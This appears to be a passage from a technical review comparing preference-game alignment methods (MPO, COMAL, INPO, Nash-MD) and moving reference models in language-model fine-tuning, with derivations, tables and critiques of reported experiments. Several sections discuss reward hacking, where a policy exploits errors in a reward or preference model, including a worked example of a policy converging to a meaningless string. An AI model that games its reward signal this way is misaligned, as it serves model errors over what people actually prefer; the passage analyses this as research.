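Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained against one opponent overfits to it. This fits the Nash-MD experiment, in which the policy trained only to beat the reference model lost to the other methods. But keeping the starting model as the magnet also limits how far the policy can move, so the fixed opponent may not be the only cause of the loss.

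### Moving the magnet or loosening the penalty

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues kept the reference model fixed throughout training. They report that MPO significantly outperformed this version, but show the result only in a chart. They attribute the difference to the bias of the regularized equilibrium. A version that limited the size of updates with clipping instead of a KL loss also did worse than MPO.

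The fixed-reference ablation has another possible explanation. Replacing the magnet at the same α lets the policy move farther from the starting model ρ₀. If each round reaches its exact solution, the policy after three rounds satisfies

π₃(y) / π₃(y′) = [ ρ₀(y) / ρ₀(y′) ] exp( Σ_n [q_n(y) − q_n(y′)] / α )

where q_n(y) is the payoff to y in round n. If payoffs stay about the same from round to round, three rounds at α = 0.2 have the same effect as a single round at α = 0.067. The largest possible change in the odds between two responses rises from a factor of e⁵, about 148, to e¹⁵, about 3.3 million.

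In the three-response game, using exact regularized equilibria, the results are:

| Magnet | Temperature α | Best responder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 52.7% |
| Replaced, after three rounds | 0.2 | 52.4% |
| Fixed | 0.067 | 52.0% |

At α = 0.2, replacing the magnet does better than keeping it fixed, but a fixed magnet with a third of the temperature does better than both. Replacing the magnet would eventually do best with more rounds, because it leads to convergence to the Nash equilibrium and a fixed magnet doesn't. Wang and colleagues didn't report a fixed-reference run at a lower temperature, or how far each model ended from the starting model, so their ablation can't separate the two explanations.

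### The variant with the penalty in the reward

MPO-RT, the variant that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, had a PKU-SafeRLHF cost of 4.36 after one round, 0.83 after two and −4.81 after three. The final result is only slightly better than training without self-play and much worse than MPO's −11.38. MPO-RT also improved less than MPO in a general-ability test with Gemma-2B, especially in the last two rounds.

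Wang and colleagues conclude that MPO-RT, which puts the penalty in the reward, works much worse than MPO, even though they regard the two methods as theoretically equivalent. But they used α = 0.02 for MPO-RT and α = 0.2 for MPO, so the methods differed in the strength of the penalty as well as its form.

MPO-RT's smaller improvement is surprising because a weaker penalty should let the policy move farther. The repeated rewards may explain it. If the code follows the pseudocode, they reduce MPO's effective α from 0.2 to 0.01, while MPO-RT's α stays at 0.02. The pull toward the magnet may therefore have been about twice as strong in MPO-RT as in MPO, not ten times weaker.

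MPO-RT's penalty is also noisier, because it uses the log-ratio of a single sampled response. A fair comparison would tune α separately for each method.

### General ability

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3-8B and a stronger preference model, also with 8 billion parameters. They divided 30,000 prompts among four rounds and set α to 0.3. The table shows scores on the six benchmarks of Open LLM Leaderboard v2.

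| Benchmark | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 41.63 | 41.61 | 42.97 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.54 | 50.72 | 51.38 |
| MATH Hard (competition mathematics) | 4.87 | 5.02 | 5.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.95 | 30.12 | 30.54 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 42.32 | 42.25 | 40.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 32.64 | 32.79 | 32.85 |
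| Average | 33.16 | 33.75 | 33.95 |

The average rose by 0.79 points, and three quarters of that gain came in the first round, before the first magnet replacement. The next three rounds added 0.20 points in total, and MuSR fell by about 1.5 points over the whole run. The table has no margins of error, so the later gains could be noise.

Wang and colleagues also used MixEval, which matches real user questions with similar questions from existing benchmarks, and its harder subset, MixEval-Hard. The overall MixEval-Hard score rose in every round, with large gains in programming and physical common sense. But scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, declined slightly, and scores on two other tasks stopped improving after the second round. On standard MixEval, the score for WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, fell in the fourth round. The GPQA score dropped sharply in the third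 round and only partly recovered.

On MixEval-Hard, MPO outperformed PPO and iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses and trains the model to favor the better ones. Both baselines learned from a reward model, while MPO learned from a preference model. The two models' RewardBench scores were within two points of each other in every category, so a more accurate preference model probably doesn't explain MPO's lead. Tuning might explain it, since Wang and colleagues ran both baselines mostly with default settings. In Dark Hex, PPO also looked far worse than magnetic mirror descent until Rudolph and colleagues tuned it.

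The experiments did not compare MPO with Nash-MD or any other game-based method. The results suggest that MPO can beat common reward-based methods, but they don't show that a moving magnet is better than other ways of solving the preference game.

### An independent rerun

Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison when they included MPO in their language-model tests of EGPO and Nash-MD. They used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and α = 0.1 for every method. The MPO code they received was written for a Bradley–Terry model, but this doesn't establish which kind of model Wang and colleagues used in their own experiments.

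Zhou and colleagues trained with each method for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then chose the two checkpoints from each method that did best against the reference model and compared them with one another.

| Opponent | MPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 66.8–68.9% |
| Online mirror descent | 52.8–54.8% |
| Nash-MD | 50.8–53.6% |
| EGPO | 46.9–49.4% |

Online mirror descent here is the magnetic update with a fixed reference model, so its row is the closest thing to an independent version of the fixed-reference ablation. MPO's small lead is consistent with a benefit from moving the magnet, but the evaluation was small, and the two methods also differed in their loss functions and in how they sampled responses.

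MPO's progress was also uneven. In the first six epochs, it won between 57% and 59% of comparisons with the reference model. Its win rate jumped to 71.9% at the seventh epoch, then fell to 66.3% by the tenth. A magnet replacement could cause such a jump, but Zhou and colleagues don't give the replacement interval.

Choosing the best checkpoints hides the later decline. At the final epoch, online mirror descent won 70.7% against the reference model, Nash-MD 72.9% and EGPO 75.2%, all more than MPO. This is a poor result for MPO, which is meant to make the last iterate reliable, although three epochs of decline in one run aren't enough to show circling.

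Zhou and colleagues describe the preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model. Both MPO and Nash-MD still beat the reference model, so these results don't form a cycle. All the pairwise results in their comparison fit a single ranking, with EGPO first and MPO second. Preferences between individual responses could still contain cycles, but comparing these models doesn't reveal any.

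### Other comparisons

Other papers mostly discuss MPO without running it. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists MPO as needing on the order of 1/δ² steps to bring the duality gap below δ. This matches the rate in MPO's appendix, which holds only for squared distance.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* used the same safety dataset to test EGPO and Nash-MD, but not MPO. Its results suggest that rankings of these methods are fragile. On each model's worst eighth of prompts, the public EGPO model gave a response that was both preferred and safer only 4.8% of the time. A retrained EGPO model reached 27.9% and Nash-MD reached 22.9%, but the difference between these two figures is smaller than their uncertainty.

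Tiapkin and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a moving magnet can help without loosening the original penalty. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with online IPO and 53.4% with an online version of DPO, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. They describe online IPO as differing from Nash Prox mainly in lacking the extra pull toward a moving policy. The results suggest that some of the benefit comes from stability, but Nash Prox is designed to reach the regularized equilibrium, so the comparisons don't test convergence to the original one.

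### How to test for convergence

A policy can improve steadily on the starting model while moving away from equilibrium. Suppose the three-response game starts from the uniform policy, with α = 0.2 and the opponent frozen as in MPO's pseudocode. After three exact rounds, the policy wins 52.3% of comparisons with the starting policy, but its KL divergence from the Nash equilibrium has risen from 0.059 to 0.190. Its win rate against the starting policy doesn't fall below 50% until the sixth round. Three or four rounds are therefore too few to reveal circling, especially in a safety experiment where most preferences may follow a simple ranking.

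A better test would use prompts whose best responses form a cycle. Researchers could collect about 50 responses to each prompt, have the preference model compare every pair, and keep the prompts for which no response beats all the others. They would then train several versions of the model for at least 20 rounds, with the same number of updates:

- a fixed magnet at several temperatures, including very low ones
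- a replaced magnet with the current policy as the opponent
- a replaced magnet with the frozen opponent

One could estimate exploitability by training a new opponent against each final model, as Sokota and colleagues did in Dark Hex. Chen and colleagues note that the duality gap in a preference game is twice the winning margin of the best single response, so the opponent only has to find one strong response to each prompt and doesn't need to learn to randomize. A separate preference model or human judges should check the opponent's wins, because they might come only from errors in the original preference model.

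The researchers should then compare models that ended at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If replacing the magnet only loosens the penalty, a model trained with a fixed magnet at a lower temperature should be just as hard to exploit. If replacement itself helps the policy approach equilibrium, the version that plays against its current policy should be harder to exploit than the fixed-magnet version. The version with the frozen opponent should become easier to exploit over many rounds if its training follows the exact updates closely enough.

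## COMAL: replacing the reference model after solving each regularized game

COMAL, short for Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm, replaces the reference model during training, as MPO does, but its opponents come from the current policy. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) develop the algorithm independently of MPO and prove that it converges even when the learner solves each regularized game only approximately. But the preferences in their largest experiments contain no cycles, so those experiments can't show whether COMAL solves games in which plain mirror descent circles.

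### The outer loop

COMAL starts with the initial model as both the policy and the reference model. Like magnet replacement in the small games, it solves each regularized game and makes the solution the next reference. It keeps the last policy when training ends. The paper calls COMAL a meta-algorithm because it can use any method that solves the regularized games. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's training already had a similar outer loop. It replaced the reference model every 400 steps, though it maximized rewards instead of win rates.

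If the learner solves every game exactly, the reference models converge to a Nash equilibrium for any positive temperature, by the proximal-point argument. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. A language model is unlikely to satisfy this assumption, though Liu and colleagues call it mild. The model gives even gibberish a tiny positive probability, but every equilibrium gives zero probability to a response that loses to every sensible answer. This matters little for exact solutions, because Abe and colleagues had already proved convergence without the assumption.

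The first version of *COMAL* (2024) covered only exact solutions. The latest version adds a theorem for approximate ones, under the same assumption about the equilibrium. In round t, the KL divergence between the exact solution and the learner's policy must be at most c/t⁴, where c depends on the game. The inner solver converges exponentially, so the number of updates per round only has to grow in proportion to ln t. Abe and colleagues had already allowed early stopping with squared distance. The new theorem extends this to KL divergence but doesn't give a convergence rate.

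One step of the printed proof wrongly assumes that no single term of a KL divergence can exceed the total. A term can exceed it because other terms may be negative. For the policies (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), the divergence is 0.020 but its first term is 0.112. The theorem still holds with a different constant, because an error of order 1/t⁴ in KL divergence means an error of order 1/t² in the probabilities, and those errors have a finite sum.

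The printed constant is also far too strict to use as a stopping rule. In the three-response game with a uniform starting policy and α = 0.2, it limits the divergence in the first round to about 3×10⁻²¹. At η = 1.25, the theorem for magnetic mirror descent guarantees a divergence that small after about 195 updates. Near the equilibrium, the policy spirals inward even if the magnet is replaced every four updates.

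### How INPO turns a game update into regression

For the inner games, Liu and colleagues use Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, designed for a fixed reference model. Its exact update is magnetic mirror descent. With β = αη/(1+αη) and η̄ = β/α, it is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−β} ρ(y)^β exp( η̄ q_t(y) )

INPO avoids the impractical sum over all responses by comparing two at a time, so that the rescaling constant cancels. Define

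h(π; y, y′) = log( π(y)/π(y′) ) − β log( ρ(y)/ρ(y′) ) − (1−β) log( π_t(y)/π_t(y′) )

The new policy is the one for which h(π; y, y′) equals η̄ [q_t(y) − q_t(y′)] for every pair. This still requires each response's average win rate against the current policy, which would take many comparisons to estimate. INPO needs only one comparison per pair. It samples both responses from π_t, asks the preference model which one wins, and minimizes the average of

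[ h(π; winner, loser) − η̄/2 ]²

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss has the same minimizer as a regression on the true win rates. The proof works because each response in a pair serves as a random opponent for the other, so a response's wins and losses, averaged over many pairs, measure its payoff against π_t.

The three-response game shows how the averaging works. Suppose the current policy is uniform. The labels' average target for h is 0.4η̄ for A over B, 0.2η̄ for B over C and 0.2η̄ for C over A. No policy can match all three targets, because they form a cycle. The best fit gives A an advantage of 0.133η̄ over B and 0.067η̄ over C, which are η̄ times the differences in their payoffs. So the update raises A relative to C even though A loses 70% of its direct comparisons with C.

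The source of the responses therefore determines which game the policy learns to play. If both responses came from the reference model, the same regression would measure payoffs against the reference. The original offline version of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an earlier method with a similar loss, works this way. Combining a frozen opponent with a replaced reference would turn the outer loop back into plain mirror descent, as in MPO's pseudocode.

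Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt and train on the best and the worst, and Liu and colleagues do the same with five. This gives clearer training examples, but the proof requires the two responses to be independent draws from the current policy, and responses selected this way are not.

### What INPO guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that INPO's exact updates, with suitably decreasing step sizes, approach the regularized equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. They assume that the log-ratio between the policy and the reference stays within some bound B. Zhou and colleagues object that the INPO paper never verifies this assumption, and that verifying it is not straightforward.

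If the updates are exact and start from the reference model, the bound always holds with B = 1/α. This is because the log-ratio is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of past payoffs, where the weights add up to at most 1/α and two payoffs can differ by at most 1. This guarantee does not extend to noisy training of a neural network. With constant step sizes, the theorem for magnetic mirror descent gives a faster, exponential rate, and Liu and colleagues prove a similar one.

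The INPO experiments were too short to test for circling, since Zhang and colleagues ran only three updates on a model based on Llama-3-8B. The trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.5% for iterative DPO using the same preference model. Without the pull toward the reference, which leaves plain mirror descent, INPO still reached 41.6%.

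### A small game with a known equilibrium

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on three responses, a, b and c, whose preferences form a cycle. Response b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The only equilibrium gives a, b and c probabilities of (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), and every method started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

Plain mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium and circled. Iterative IPO did the same, because exactly minimizing its loss is one step of mirror descent. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which approximates that step, behaved almost identically. Iterative DPO jumped between nearly deterministic policies, because in each round it moved toward the response that beat the previous favorite.

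INPO converged to the equilibrium of the game regularized toward its starting policy. Solving the equilibrium condition at α = 0.1 gives a policy of about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), against which a best responder wins 53% of comparisons. COMAL used the same temperature and step size but replaced the reference policy after every 25 updates, 200 times in total. Its gap from the original game's equilibrium fell to roughly 10⁻¹¹.

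COMAL did not come close to solving each inner game in those 25 updates. The linear calculation used earlier for magnet replacement shows what stopping early costs in this game at the experiment's settings, α = 0.1 and η̄ = 0.3:

| Updates before each replacement | Divergence from the inner solution that remains | Divergence from the Nash equilibrium after one replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 100% |
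| 25 (used in the experiment) | 24% | 77% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |
| Exact solution | 0% | 19% |

Replacing the reference model after ten updates per game makes no progress. With 50 updates per game instead of 25, COMAL would have converged about three times as fast per update. Solving each game more precisely than 50 updates allow gains almost nothing.

### Experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

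In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had first trained to follow instructions. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 instructions, and divided them into six parts, using one part for each INPO update. They replaced the reference model after every six updates, or one full pass through the data.

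The compute budget allowed 18 updates per method, which took about 100 hours on eight Nvidia A6000 GPUs. COMAL therefore worked through only three regularized games and replaced the reference model after each of the first two. The table shows how often the preference model used in training preferred COMAL's final answers on the AlpacaEval prompts.

| Opponent | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
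| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| IPO | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| INPO, reference fixed | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO, reference replaced at every update | 60.2% | 56.9% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so all these wins are larger than chance would explain. Liu and colleagues used the best checkpoints from the INPO and iterative IPO runs, which makes the comparison harder for COMAL.

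The Llama result may also be due to a change in step size. INPO and iterative IPO both got much worse at the seventh update. To prevent this in COMAL, Liu and colleagues reduced the step size η̄ from 500 to 10 when they first replaced the reference. They also ran INPO with the smaller steps from the start, and COMAL beat that version 86.1% of the time. But they didn't report INPO with the same change of step size partway through, so we can't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the smaller steps.

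The Qwen comparison is better controlled because every iterative method kept the same step size throughout. The MPO experiments could not rule out that replacing the reference helps only by loosening the penalty. The Qwen results give some evidence against this explanation, because COMAL beat iterative IPO, which replaces its reference at every update and is therefore even less constrained.

These settings are far outside the range covered by the convergence theorem. Liu and colleagues fixed β at 1/3, so η̄ = 500 corresponds to α of about 0.0007, for which the theorem holds only up to η̄ of about 0.0013. An exact update with η̄ = 500 would multiply the odds of a response by 148 for each percentage point of advantage in win rate. One pass through 10,000 pairs at a low learning rate probably produces a much smaller change, so the actual step size is unknown.

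### Preferences without a cycle

To imitate disagreement among people, Liu and colleagues built their preference model from two reward models with equal weights. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the scores that the two reward models give to responses A and B. Then

P(A over B) = ½ σ(d₁) + ½ σ(d₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1+e^{−d})

Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this probability is above one half exactly when d₁ + d₂ is positive. The majority preference therefore follows the sum of the two scores, which can't produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a mixture of two reward models does produce a cycle, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rather than the equal weights used in training.

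Without ties, the equilibrium for each prompt is the single response with the highest total score, and plain mirror descent also converges to it with small enough steps. COMAL's lead over iterative IPO could come from more stable training, but not from escaping a cycle in the majority preferences.

COMAL's lead over iterative IPO also mostly disappeared when a different judge, GPT-4, evaluated the Qwen models. COMAL scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval and 63.0 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, while iterative IPO scored 42.9 and 64.5. Liu and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard compares every model with one fixed opponent, and an equilibrium policy isn't optimized for that. Still, some of COMAL's advantage may be specific to the preference model that trained it. COMAL's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding stayed close to those of the starting models or improved.

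### Deciding when an inner game is solved

Replacing the reference on a fixed schedule of every six updates doesn't test whether the learner has solved the game. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues planned instead to replace it when INPO began "to converge or overfit". They trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 updates, or seven passes through the prompts, at about five hours per update on eight GPUs. INPO's win rate barely improved, and even fell slightly, between updates 12 and 24, so they replaced the reference after update 12 and reduced the step size at the same time.

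A flat win rate can mean that the policy has reached the regularized equilibrium, or that training has stalled or overfitted. The equilibrium condition is a more direct check. For any two responses, α times the difference in their log-ratios of policy to reference probability should equal the difference in their win rates against the current policy. Researchers could estimate those win rates for a sample of responses and replace the reference once the mismatch is small, which would require extra comparisons but no extra training.

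In the longer run, COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass, while INPO began to get worse after the fifth. The table gives COMAL's win rates from two comparisons by Liu and colleagues, one using each method's best checkpoint and the other using its last.

| Opponent | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DPO | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| IPO | 68.8% | 65.1% |
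| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, larger steps | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| INPO, smaller steps | 55.2% | 58.4% |

At its best, INPO with larger steps was about as good as COMAL, since 51.3% is within the margin of error of an even result. COMAL's lead grew by the end because INPO declined more. COMAL lost about three points against DPO and four against IPO, neither of which trained for multiple rounds, but these drops are small enough to be noise. The experiment used a preference model that compares responses directly and could contain cycles, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many it had.

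### Later work on the same problem

Several later papers try to avoid nested games. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO can get within ε of a Nash equilibrium with a single loop, a uniform reference and a temperature proportional to ε. The number of updates grows as 1/ε, ignoring logarithms, and COMAL has no such guarantee. But the proof limits the step size to roughly one over twice the number of possible responses, so the bound is useless for whole responses from a language model. Zhou and colleagues did not test COMAL.

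Chen and colleagues remove the regularization as well. They prove that optimistic multiplicative weights converges exponentially in preference games after an initial phase. Their approach avoids the bias of a fixed reference and the need to decide when to replace it. However, the slow cases that Lazarsfeld and colleagues found suggest that the initial phase could be very long.

Tiapkin and colleagues classify COMAL among methods with only asymptotic guarantees. Unlike their own method, COMAL does not permanently regularize the policy toward the starting model, so its objective does not prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the preference model as the reference model is repeatedly replaced.

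Exploration is a separate difficulty. INPO learns only from responses that its current policy produces, so it may take a long time to find a good response that the reference model rarely gives. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that the regret of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially with 1/α. Its alternative method trains an additional policy to explore and adds a penalty similar to supervised fine-tuning. COMAL's theorem doesn't address this problem because it assumes that the inner solver can find a good approximate solution.

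## How the choices of magnet compare

In the table, the opponent is the policy against which the learner measures its payoffs.

| Case | Magnet | When it moves | Opponent | Proof | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small poker games, fixed magnet | Uniform policy | Never | Current policy | Exponential convergence to the regularized equilibrium (sequence form) | Distance to known equilibria |
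| Small poker games, annealing | Uniform policy | Never, but the temperature falls | Current policy | None | Exact exploitability |
| Small poker games, trailing magnet | Moving average of past policies | After every update | Current policy | None | Exact exploitability |
| Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Uniform policy | Never | Current policy | None for neural networks | Exact exploitability |
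| DeepNash | Earlier policy | Gradually, in preset stages | Current policy | Convergence to a Nash equilibrium if every stage reaches its exact solution | Games against people and programs |
| Ataraxos | Random piece, then random move | Never, but the temperature falls | Current policy | None | Games against top players |
| Nash-MD | Reference model | Never | Mixture of current policy and magnet | Convergence to the regularized equilibrium at rate 1/T | Win rates judged by a larger model |
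| MPO | Earlier policy | At preset intervals | The magnet, in the pseudocode | Convergence to a Nash equilibrium, but only for play against the current policy | Safety and benchmark scores |
| COMAL | Earlier policy | At preset intervals | Current policy | Convergence to a Nash equilibrium if the inner solutions are accurate enough | Distance to equilibrium in a small game, win rates for language models |

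For language models, the evidence for moving the magnet consists of win rates and benchmark scores. These can't directly measure the downside of moving it, but the equilibrium condition puts an upper limit on that downside.

### How far a moving magnet can drift

Solving one regularized game can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/α), as with Nash-MD. At α = 0.2, this cap is 148. With a fixed magnet, the cap holds however long training runs. With magnet replacement, each game starts from the solution of the last, so the caps multiply. After n replacements the cap is exp(n/α), which is about 3.3 million for n = 3 and 5 × 10²¹ for n = 10.

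The policy may stay far below this cap. In the three-response game, the odds of C over A start at 1 and end up at only 2, even after unlimited replacements, because payoff differences vanish as the policy approaches equilibrium. But if one response beats all the others, its odds grow with every replacement, which is desirable only if the preference model is correct that people prefer that response.

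Suppose a preference model rates all sensible responses equally but always prefers one meaningless string to them. The starting model produces this string once in a million answers. The string's win probability is exactly 0.5 higher than a sensible response's, whatever the current policy. Each game at α = 0.2 therefore multiplies the string's odds by e^{2.5}, or about 12.

| Games solved | Cap on the change in odds | Probability of the meaningless string |
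|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.0012% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.18% |
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 21% |
| 7 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 98% |

The probability would stay at 0.0012% with a fixed magnet. If the magnet moves, the policy converges to always giving the string, as the theorems imply. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game that the preference model defines, so a more accurate solver would not help.

Small errors can also add up if they keep favoring the same response. If every estimated win probability is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the errors can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to 1.6 in one game. After ten games that factor could reach 148, which is the most that real preferences and errors combined can change the odds in a single game.

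### Moving the reference model outside games

Two groups have tested moving reference models in ordinary preference training, where the policy has no opponent. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, used offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of compared responses. They tested the best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), along with IPO and a related method called KTO. DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. They either copied the current policy into the reference model at a fixed interval or blended a fraction of the policy's weights into it after every step.

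The next table compares DPO with and without periodic replacement, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of answers, and the comparisons not counted in the table were ties. The run lasts about 1,256 steps, so a shorter interval between replacements allows more of them.

| Steps between replacements | Replacements | Moving reference wins | Fixed reference wins |
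|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8% | 34.6% |

Frequent replacement clearly made the model worse. The gains at long intervals are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Elsewhere, the paper reports a narrower lead for the 512-step interval, 39.8% to 36.8%. IPO showed a similar pattern. KTO lost 88% of comparisons at 64 steps, but it also lost 79% at 1,024 steps, and a single replacement is unlikely to cause that much drift.

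For gradual updates, blending in 50% to 60% of the policy's weights at each step worked best with DPO. At 80% the advantage disappeared, and at 90% both training and text generation became unstable, as they did with replacement intervals below 16 steps. These results are hard to reconcile with the table, because at 60% the average policy in the blend is less than one step old. The reference therefore follows the policy far more closely than it does with a 64-step interval, yet the model did better.

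The best interval also depended on the model and data. For Llama-3-8B it was 32 steps, which meant replacing the reference about 14 times in a 478-step run. Compared with a fixed reference, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 27.7%, and IPO's from 14.4% to 28.1%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the fixed-reference scores came from an earlier paper and the 32-step interval was the best of five tried on the same benchmark.

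The MPO experiments did not show whether a moving magnet does more than loosen the penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this for offline methods by varying the penalty strength and comparing models at the same KL divergence from the starting model. At large divergences, GPT-4 rated models trained with a moving reference higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. DPO with a penalty strength of 0.01 ended about as far from the starting model as the moving-reference versions did with 0.03. The drift formula predicts this ratio when the reference is replaced every 512 steps, because two replacements make three games, and three games at 0.03 allow the same total change as one game at 0.01.

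During offline training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses often fall, which shifts probability to text that appears in neither. The loss also becomes flatter as the policy moves away from the reference, which makes the shift hard to reverse. Replacing the reference restores the curvature. This explanation may not apply to MPO or COMAL, because they sample new responses from the current policy, so the preference model can penalize strange text if the policy starts producing it.

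Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied training that does sample new responses. They took the idea of resetting the reference from ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs. By their account, ProRL resets the reference when the reward stops rising, so that the KL penalty does not overwhelm the reward. They found it useful to keep training past that point, so they instead reset the reference every 200 steps.

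In the reward-based version of the drift formula, k stages with a penalty of α produce the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of α/k, provided the reward is fixed and each stage reaches its exact optimum. In theory, then, resets have no advantage over a weaker penalty when rewards are fixed, but they can have one in a preference game because the payoffs change with the opponent.

In practice, resets did much better. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a small reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model had labeled the small model's training data and also scored the final summaries, so the researchers could tell when a policy was exploiting the small model's mistakes. The table shows how often the larger model scored each policy's summaries above the reference summaries.

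| Model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed penalty matched the resets. Keeping the reference fixed and weakening the penalty as α/k in stage k helped but still fell short. In another comparison, a run with resets and a penalty of 0.3 earned about the same reward from the small model after 1,200 steps as a run with a fixed reference and a penalty of 0.06, but the judge scored the run with resets much higher.

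In theory, both reach the same end point, so Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient jumps and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights matter less. The small reward model was also more accurate on the responses the policy produced there. Longer intervals between resets worked better but required more computation.

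On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly worse with 1.5 billion and clearly worse with 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion model with three different starting policies and reward models, and resets beat the fixed reference only with the most accurate reward model. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the argument that a moving reference amplifies the reward model's errors.

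Resets also changed DPO's win rates only slightly in the summarization test, by between −1.4 and +1.8 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported for Llama-3, though the tasks and models were different.

Other methods limit drift more directly. One is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, which is costly. Another, Elastic Reset, periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of its own weights, then restarts that average from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues also tried penalizing large gradients without any pull toward a reference. This did better than either kind of reference at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm, reaching 59.2% with the largest.

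*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) keeps the reference model but has it make minimal corrections to the policy's outputs. The constraint tightens when the outputs get worse and relaxes when they improve. The paper reports substantially higher rewards in dialogue and code generation, but a policy can also get higher rewards by exploiting the reward model.

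### What each setting changes

| Change | Speed | Bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Faster within each game, but each replacement covers less distance | Usually larger with a fixed magnet | Lower cap per game |
| Magnet closer to equilibrium | Less distance to cover | Smaller | Same cap, measured from a better starting point |
| Longer interval between replacements | Slower once each game is nearly solved | Lasts longer before the next replacement reduces it | Slower |
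| Faster trailing rate | Faster at first, but the policy spirals outward if the magnet follows too closely | None if the policy settles with every response in use | Faster |

The temperature and the interval have to be chosen together. If a run of N updates replaces the magnet every T updates, the cap on the change in log-odds is about N/(αT). For the smallest Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tried penalties between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets and between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference, which follows this pattern. A 1,500-step run with resets every 200 steps has about seven full stages, so a penalty of 0.3 in each is equivalent to a single penalty of about 0.04, which is within the range for a fixed reference.

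A higher temperature is not necessarily safer when the magnet moves. In the three-response game, halving the divergence from the Nash equilibrium takes about 35 magnet replacements at α = 1, and by then the cap on the odds is e³⁵. At α = 0.2, it takes two replacements and the cap is e¹⁰. Each game is safer at a high temperature, but the policy needs so many games that errors in the preference model can accumulate more.

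A trailing magnet has a similar cap. Suppose the magnet's log-probabilities move a fraction w of the way toward the policy's after each update, and one response always beats another by the largest possible margin. The log-odds of the policy and the magnet eventually grow by the same amount v per update. The magnet can grow by v only if it is v/w behind the new policy, which puts it v/w − v behind the current one. With β = αη/(1+αη), the magnetic update then gives

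v = β/α − β ( v/w − v ), so v = 1 / ( 1/η + α/w )

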